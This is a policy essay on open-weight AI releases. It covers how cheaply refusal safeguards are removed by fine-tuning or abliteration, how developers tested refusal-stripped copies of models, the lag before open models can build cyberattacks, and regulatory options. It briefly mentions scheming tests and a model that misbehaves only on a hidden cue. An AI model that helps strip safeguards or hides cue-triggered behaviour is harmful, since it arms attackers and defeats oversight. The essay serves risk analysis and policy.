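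The team first used reward-based training to make the model refuse almost no unsafe requests, without noticeably harming its general ability. They then trained some copies to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web search, and others in hacking.

In biology, they compared the fine-tuned copy with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests another open model already did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B without the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the copy did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web search. It was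 worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Training the model for hacking improved it very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model beat o3. On simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

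OpenAI judged the results against its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach this threshold in either field. OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision.

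The test supports that decision fairly well for biology. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, which makes its own model look more dangerous by comparison and so errs on the side of caution. For hacking, the team compared the model only with o3, so the results don't show what it added beyond the open models of the time. The team also acknowledges that its training data were limited and its tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, though it doubts this would be easy. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

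### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026, and Inkling-Small, with 276 billion, two weeks later. It ran its own evaluations on both models, did a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst they could do, and had four outside organisations test them. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues developed their toolkit, covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

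Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the weapons and hacking assessment included "refusal-suppressed variants", which are copies with their safeguards removed. The company concluded that Inkling would not give attackers material help beyond what existing open models offered. *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same conclusion for the smaller model.

The conclusion is plausible, because stronger open models already existed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer tasks, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But the model cards give safety scores only for the versions with refusals, such as Inkling's 98.6% on StrongREJECT (higher is safer on the company's scale). Without scores for the copies with refusals removed, outsiders cannot calculate the safety gap or check how close the models came to adding a material risk.

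In November 2026, the company changed its release process for its next model. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could use the model on the company's servers at once, but the weights would stay private until outside safety testing was complete. This staged release gives testers a chance to find a problem while the company can still act on it.

### What a release adds

Both companies relied partly on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible:

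marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the model − expected harm if it doesn't

Publishing even a very dangerous model adds little harm if attackers can already download one that is equally dangerous and just as easy to use.

How much risk a model's release adds depends on what else is available, which can change even during a test. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis of GPT-OSS-120B, so SecureBio did not compare it with either. General ability also rises quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave that model 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, which was released only 14 weeks earlier. The same model might therefore add serious risk if released in July but very little if released in November.

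An obvious objection to this is that developers can use each release to justify the next. Suppose the best stripped open model scores 40% on a test of hazardous skills, and experts expect a novice to be able to do serious harm with a model that scores 60%. Every developer agrees to publish only models that beat the best existing one by 4 points or less. After five releases that each add 4 points, the best open model scores 60%, even though every developer followed the rule.

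Something similar may already be happening with hacking. In the 2025 tests, GPT-OSS-120B and o3 could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The developer of a slightly weaker model can truthfully say that publishing it adds little to what attackers already have.

Developers can reasonably reply that if anyone can already download a rival's model that is nearly as dangerous, withholding theirs does little to stop attackers and deprives everyone else of a useful model. This is a good argument about one release, but the objection concerns the total effect of many. Wallace and colleagues accept the objection and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. In the example, a rule against publishing any model that scores 60% with its safeguards removed would block the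 fifth release, whatever else was available. A single developer can adopt such a limit, but it won't keep the capability from the public unless others adopt it too.

The reply also holds only if the existing model is a real substitute for the new one. A closed model is a poor substitute because its provider keeps control of it. A larger open model may also be a poor substitute because it needs more hardware. Inkling and Inkling-Small scored 41 and 40 on an earlier version of the same index, but the compressed version of Inkling needs at least four data-centre chips of the newest type that Thinking Machines lists, while Inkling-Small's needs one. A smaller model can therefore make the same ability available to more people without raising any test score. Thinking Machines Lab says it considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

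### A checklist for judging a test

A developer that reports having tested a stripped model may have tried one weak attack and stopped when it failed. Six things help a reader judge whether the result can support a release decision:

- Several kinds of attack. A developer that tries only one measures the strength of that attack. Fine-tuning on harmful examples got Llama 3.1 8B to answer 73% of harmful biology requests, but abliteration got it to answer 98%. The attacks should include harmless fine-tuning, since 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised the same model's figure from 0% to 74%.
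- A search over settings. Small changes to the settings were enough to defeat TAR, and TamperBench tries 40 versions of each attack. Without a search, a developer may mistake a badly run attack for a safe model.
- A limit on lost utility. Without one, a tester may conclude that a model isn't dangerous when the attack has merely damaged it. Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage. Fine-tuning on harmful examples left the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B in biology at 57%, but its score for answering ordinary trivia questions fell from 80% to 58%.
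- Repeated runs. If an attack works one time in five, a developer that runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. With ten independent runs, the chance that all of them fail is about 11%. Wallace and colleagues give margins of error for their scores, but these cover variation in the model's answers and not variation between training runs.
- Outside testers. The developer usually wants to release the model, and may stop looking once the results are good enough. Outsiders need the weights or a stripped copy, enough time, and permission to publish what they find. They should also cover every field that matters to the decision. OpenAI reported outside tests of GPT-OSS-120B for biology but not for hacking.
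- A written threshold, fixed beforehand. A developer that sees the score first can always decide that it is acceptable. OpenAI had defined "High" in advance, though in words that leave room for judgement about what counts as meaningful help. Thinking Machines' model cards give no figure for how much extra help would have been "material". When the company announced Inkling 2 Small, it said that it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside testing. Announcing a date before the results are in makes it harder to act on a bad one, and a threshold published at the same time would have shown what result would stop the release.

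## What the balance implies for rules on releasing weights

Removing a model's refusals costs so little that refusal training can't justify publishing the model's weights. But publishing them may still be harmless. A small model that drafts discharge letters and knows little chemistry is about as harmless without its refusals as with them. The harm from a release depends on what the model can do without its refusals, who gains from having it, and how well other people can defend themselves.

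The main policies on open weights make different assumptions about these facts.

| Policy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | The stripped model can't do serious harm, or it helps defenders at least as much as attackers |
| Release only after tests of the stripped model | Testers can get roughly what an attacker could out of the model, and someone will act on a bad result |
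| Staged release | Testers and defenders can use the extra time, and no equally capable open model appears in the meantime |
| Duties on hosts and model hubs | Much of the harmful use passes through them |
| Export controls | The government controls something that developers or attackers need and can't easily get elsewhere |
| Bans | The people who would obey the ban are the ones whose actions matter |

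### What openness is worth

Open weights have benefits that a closed service can't fully match. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and count on it not to change or disappear. A hospital that handles confidential letters has good reason to want all three. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that people can adapt open models to languages and subjects that commercial products neglect.

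Safety research also benefits from open weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model near the frontier, and one of AISI's teams needs access to weights for some of its work. The experiments on TAR, SEAM and the one-example repair all required changing models' weights. If companies stopped releasing the weights of capable models, few people outside those companies could do such work on them.

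Open models are also often cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. A hospital testing its own network and a criminal attacking it would save the same amount.

The fullest industry case for openness is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed it at first. The list has since grown to more than 250, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter argues that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, that competition lowers prices, and that customers keep control of their data. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and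 that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it says defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outside researchers who can examine a model will find and fix more of its flaws.

The letter supports this last claim by comparing open weights with open-source software, but the comparison only partly works. The letter is right that hospitals and hosting companies want repairs, just as people running a web server want a flaw fixed because it exposes them to attack. But someone who downloaded a model because it will help with poisoning won't install a repair that stops it from helping.

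Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on July 27. He agreed with it about access, competition and customers' control, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that it helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population against it would take years. Thinking Machines Lab considers the balance uncertain in hacking, since the same model can help people find flaws to fix or to exploit.

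The answer probably differs between fields. Software companies can send out a fix within weeks of learning about a flaw, so early access to a capable model is valuable to them. No comparably quick fix exists for a new virus. The letter's argument about defence is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology, and even in hacking it depends on how much time defenders get.

### How long defenders have

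As long as only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor its use, ban accounts and give trusted defenders early access. Once an open model catches up, attackers can get the same ability without refusals for a few thousand dollars or less. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, describes one way to measure the lag between open and closed models. He takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The lag at release is more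 useful to defenders, since it shows how long they had before the weights came out.

The table lists this alongside other recent estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI.

| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
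| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon's Ergo, the best US open model | 175 days at release, 177 by December 3 |

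These estimates range from about two to seven months. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, since it had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again, because Epoch AI uses different tests. Raschka's figures for general ability show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

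Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so defenders with access to those models could have more time than the table suggests. But a single dangerous ability can spread faster than an average suggests. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

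Defenders can use only part of the lag between closed and open models to find and fix flaws. Suppose that a closed model gains a new hacking ability on January 1. Its developer needs a month to give defenders access, they need two months to find and fix the flaws it reveals, and users take another two months to install the fixes. If open models are six months behind, users finish updating a month before an open model has the same ability. If open models are four months behind, attackers have a month to use one against people who haven't updated.

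Fasano and colleagues report that, in the months before GLM-5.3, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Delivering fixes faster would therefore help defenders even if the lag stayed the same.

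Blanco also cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, as observing that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. Lambert considers this evidence against banning open models, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a month is short and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, anyone making a serious case for restriction should eventually be able to cite harm, or tests that predict it well.

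A dangerous ability is even harder to control when a model that has it can run on a home computer, because no cloud company can notice its use. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year or less. On that estimate, a government that relies on monitoring rented chips has a year or less before people can use the same ability without renting any.

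### Testing before release

In 2024 the NTIA advised monitoring open weights instead of restricting them, which was reasonable at the time. The evidence on hacking has since changed, because an open model can now build complete attacks. Under the NTIA's approach, this would warrant new decisions about such models but not restrictions on all open weights.

Amodei proposes mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He praises industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He argues that whether open models carry extra risk should be tested rather than assumed. The evidence on removing safeguards supports this approach, provided that the tests include a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

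Because removing safeguards is cheap, a rule that requires testing a model without them is easier to follow. Any developer that can afford to train a capable model can afford to remove the safeguards from a copy. The tests cost more because they need experts and a serious attempt to draw out dangerous abilities.

Measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are removed would separate harmless models from dangerous ones better than testing whether the safeguards survive. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access, with open weights for deliberately limited models and no public downloads for those at or near the frontier. Regulators would place a model partly by its abilities and partly by its demonstrated safety, including whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. But all 21 models in TamperBench lost their safeguards, including one with only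 0.6 billion parameters. A regulator who applied the survival test strictly would give nearly every open model the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier, even if it could do very little.

Critics distrust the companies that propose such tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the Trump adviser David Sacks and others warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI, which Axios placed on Anthropic's side, signed the open letter within days. The concern is fair, because closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. Exempting less capable models would reduce it, as would having people who don't sell models run the tests and set the threshold. But a commercial motive doesn't make the evidence wrong, and many of the findings on how cheaply safeguards can be removed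 come from university researchers and journalists.

Amodei acknowledges that a national rule has a more basic weakness. Anyone can download weights released in any country, so testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China also has an interest in preventing them. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that agreement would be easier if both countries had open models near the frontier, since their commitments would then be comparable. If only China had them, a US proposal for safety rules could look like an attempt to hold back a rival. Amazon's release of Ergo about two months later brought the United States somewhat closer to the position he recommends.

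### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines Lab recommends asking before each step towards openness whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A developer can first offer monitored access on its own servers, then fine-tuning there, and can give vetted defenders early access. At each step, it should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to publish today might be safe to publish later, once people have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

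Casper and colleagues also favour staged release, because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while the weights are still private. During that period, developers can also repair safeguards that customers' fine-tuning has damaged, or withdraw the model if the repair fails.

The lag limits how long a stage can usefully last. Suppose a company keeps a model on its own servers for six months, but a rival publishes an equally capable one after three. The company has made its customers wait six months to delay attackers by three. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant. A delay is most useful for a model well ahead of other open ones, provided defenders have something specific to do with the time.

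### Duties on hosts and model hubs

A law could require fine-tuning services to test the models they customise and repair any that have lost their safeguards. This would not be a heavy burden, because the computing for a repair costs between a few cents and about $4 for the small models that researchers have timed. The law should require each repaired model to reach a specified test result. Some repairs only partly work, so requiring only a fixed amount of retraining could leave a dangerous model in service.

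Such a duty would protect honest customers from accidents and stop attackers who depend on a hosting service. Rules could also require hubs to label stripped models and remove those whose makers advertise them for crime, though this would mainly hinder casual users. The total benefit is uncertain without good figures for the share of harmful use that passes through hosting services.

Governments could also require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers, which would matter most for models too large to run at home. Requiring these companies to detect the removal of safeguards would be harder, because a customer removing them may use the chips in much the same way as a hospital fine-tuning a model.

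### The law in force

The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A model usually counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

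Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, they must make the weights, architecture and usage information public, and the licence must allow anyone to use, change and share the model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users.

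The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though the last duty means little when anyone may download the model. The FAQ does not say whether the adversarial tests must include a copy of the model with its refusals removed, which is the most important point for an open model.

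The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

Under guidelines that do not bind the courts, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. This spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork. A threshold based on computation can identify large training projects, but it misses people who remove safeguards because they use far less computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours on GLM-5.3 come to about 4.4 × 10²¹ operations, even at the fast rate of 558 trillion a second, which is about 1/750 of that threshold.

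In the United States, federal review before release is voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026 instructed agencies to set up the review framework and a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not prohibit them from publishing weights.

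### Export controls

The US government has used export law against a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 12 directive in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web calls this the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic has since made newer Fable models publicly available.

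A developer cannot switch off weights it has already published. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the process. For a dangerous model, that means before publication. A US rule from January 2025 controlled the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights.

Just Security argues against controlling exports of open models because developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. It recommends judging each model separately instead of restricting them all. This fits the evidence on removal, because a model stripped of its safeguards is equally available to criminals at home and abroad.

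Controls on chips act much earlier, when models are trained. Training a leading model takes far more chips than removing its safeguards, so limiting the supply can slow the training of new models but can't stop people from removing safeguards. Amodei supports limits on chip sales to China, mainly to prevent its government from gaining a military advantage. He adds that the limits would hamper the training of models outside US jurisdiction.

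The administration tightened these limits on November 16. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced US chips that they are not allowed to buy. It does not restrict published weights. If it slows Chinese developers by a couple of months, defenders gain that time, since the best open models are Chinese. Tang also reports that smuggling is a problem, so the size of the gain is hard to predict.

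Amodei also wants action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. This costs much less than training from scratch, and he says it can bring Chinese models within a few months of US ones. Microsoft and the other signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but support action against unlawful copying. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint awkward coming from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. Limiting distillation would affect release policy in the same way as limiting chips, by lengthening the lag.

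### Bans and the Chinese models

Kimi K3's arrival in July 2026 made this a political dispute. The model came close to the best US ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distillation. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were also considering limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off US access to their technology without a licence.

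No such listing had followed by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The response consisted of limits on procurement, support for US open models, and technical measures by US companies against distillation. The November rule dealt with chips. At the start of December 2026, no general ban on using Chinese open-weight models had been announced.

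Amodei opposes banning US businesses from using open-weight models because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The evidence on removing safeguards supports his position, since an attacker can remove them from a downloaded copy at home, and banning a hospital from using the model would not prevent that.

Limits on government purchases have a better justification, which is the user's safety. The experiments on conditional misalignment showed that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a request contains a particular cue. An agency that can't rule out such a cue may reasonably decline to use a model from a developer it distrusts.

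Hedlin argues that a US ban on publishing weights would leave China to supply the world's open models. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026, so a US ban would have blocked the weaker model and left the stronger one available.

Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to US developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants it to favour secure US open models in its purchasing, and wants closed developers to sell the right to distil their models. His plan depends on safeguards that users can't easily remove, and nobody has yet made refusals hard to remove. The promised money could help if developers received it only when their safeguards survived independent tests, because developers' own claims have held up badly. But safer US models would mainly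 protect ordinary users, since an attacker would choose the least protected model that was capable enough.

The best argument for a ban concerns the first open model to cross a serious threshold, such as giving novices real help with a biological weapon. No later repair could undo its release, and no existing hardening method would keep its safeguards in place. The Next Web objects that restricting a capable model removes the capability only from people who follow the rules. That is true when attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, but the first model of its kind has no equivalent. A rule that required developers to test models with their safeguards removed, and barred the release of any that exceeded a fixed limit, would block that first release and leave most other open models alone. The developer with the best open model is the most likely to reach the limit first. In December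 2026 that developer was Chinese, so a rule that applied only in the United States would probably not cover it.
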